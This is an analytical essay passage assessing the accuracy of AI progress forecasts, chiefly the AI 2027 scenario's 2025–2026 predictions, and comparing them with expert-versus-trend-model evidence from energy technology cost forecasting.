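*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then AI research, leading to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It gives numerical predictions for many specific dates, so its authors can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. If real progress runs at 70% of the scenario's pace, something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 17 months in reality. At 90%, it takes a little over 13.

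In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded predictions they had helped write. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, though grades for individual predictions varied widely.

- *SWE-bench Verified.* The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%.
- *Revenue.* OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
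- *Company value.* OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, a value that the leading company in the scenario had reached in June.
- *Time horizons.* METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging by category, so that those seven count as one, gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

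The estimate of 70% to 90% comes from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which the same group published in August. Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in which predictions the group graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but it means the two figures are not directly comparable.

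Revenue has since pulled further ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion at that time, according to Todd. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and leading companies' security was worse than predicted.

The scenario's events in 2027 depend most on its forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. It predicted that AI would make the software side 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In August its authors thought reality was well behind that forecast. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is close to the scenario's figure, but the estimate measures overall progress and is very uncertain.

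Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, which is fair for 2025 and 2026. But it describes the path its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The scenario's boldest claims are about 2027, so nobody can grade them yet.

### Forecasts that were too high

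Lists of famous predictions give a very different impression from the surveys. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only hit was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. However, the site looks for the loudest predictions, and people who make those are more likely to be wrong by a wide margin.

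One of the four misses was Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction for the same year, that coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate. Graders will call such a prediction right if they only require that programmers hand over hours of work to agents, but not if they require an agent that can replace an employee.

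In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers predicted dates that were too early for game playing and robotics and too late for language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

Year-ahead predictions by people who follow the field closely have a middling record. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. As with Brooks's list, the success rate depends on how safe the predictions were.

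*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. The scorecard rates three major predictions as on track and four as open or too early to judge. The only clearly wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Experts and trend lines outside AI

Energy researchers have tested expert judgement against trend models more directly. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from various past years of the cost of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some were estimates that experts had given in interviews or surveys. Meng and colleagues produced the others with statistical models, using only the data available at the time.

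The models extended one of two kinds of trend. In the first, named after Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In the second, Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the cost was *c*<sub>0</sub> when total production was *Q*<sub>0</sub>, then at production *Q* it is

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>(*Q*/*Q*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*b*</sup>.

With *b* at 0.32, for example, every doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20%.

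The models did better overall than the experts. Their medians were closer to the real costs, which fell within the models' ranges much more often. The experts' ranges were usually too narrow, which *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes as a common fault in technology forecasts. But both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that the comparison covered four types of model and one way of consulting experts, so questioning experts better might narrow the gap.

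Sievert and colleagues (2024) describe one such method in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, rather than to predict its future cost. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. They already knew those costs, which makes the test easier than a real forecast. Still, the method can be used for a new technology that has no cost trend of its own.

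This evidence applies only partly to AI. Energy costs in 2009 and 2019 can be compared in dollars per kilowatt-hour, but researchers replace AI benchmarks as they saturate. Production data also provide a physical explanation for falling costs, while a chart of benchmark scores provides no such explanation for AI progress.

Predictions about AI's own forecasting ability provide a small test of the two methods. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that people who extend lines on graphs had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In 2025, the experienced forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't yet compete with the best human forecasters, and doubted that they were the right tool for forecasting. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the claim about their ability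 had probably been true at the time, but no longer doubted that they were the right tool.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on its own set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The trend line gave the correct date. Winning one tournament involves a good deal of luck, but the July parity result does not depend on that win.

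### Skill, optimism and luck

When progress speeds up, anyone who habitually expects a lot of it will look skilful. We can use AI Digest's survey to estimate how large this effect is by imagining a forecaster who knew nothing about the benchmarks and just doubled every increase in log-odds that the median respondent expected. The table leaves out RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast with doubled steps | Result |
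|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 83% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 87% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 58% | 40.7% |

This forecaster would have looked very skilled on Cybench but done worse than the median on the other three benchmarks. So blind optimism was not enough to do well on benchmarks in 2025. It would have done much better on revenue, and on mathematics in 2026, so a record that rests mainly on those two subjects is weak evidence of skill.

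The studies also overlap. FrontierMath appears in both AI Digest's survey and Todd's scores, time horizons in both the panel and the grading of *AI 2027*, and revenue in nearly all of them. Many of the misses stem from the same development, the rapid improvement of reasoning models and the agents built on them, so ten forecasts that were too low for this reason aren't ten independent pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

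Crediting a forecast's accuracy to a method is even harder. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts to AI Digest, 22 were vague, and some wrote only that they had extrapolated previous trends. Many forecasters also use judgement to adjust a trend, as Cotra did for 2026. None of the AI studies randomly assigned people to extend a trend or rely on judgement. The 2022 tournament comes closest, because its trend formula involved no judgement about individual questions, but the tournament covered far more than AI.

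Forecasters who are accurate about the next year or two may not be accurate about the long run. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.
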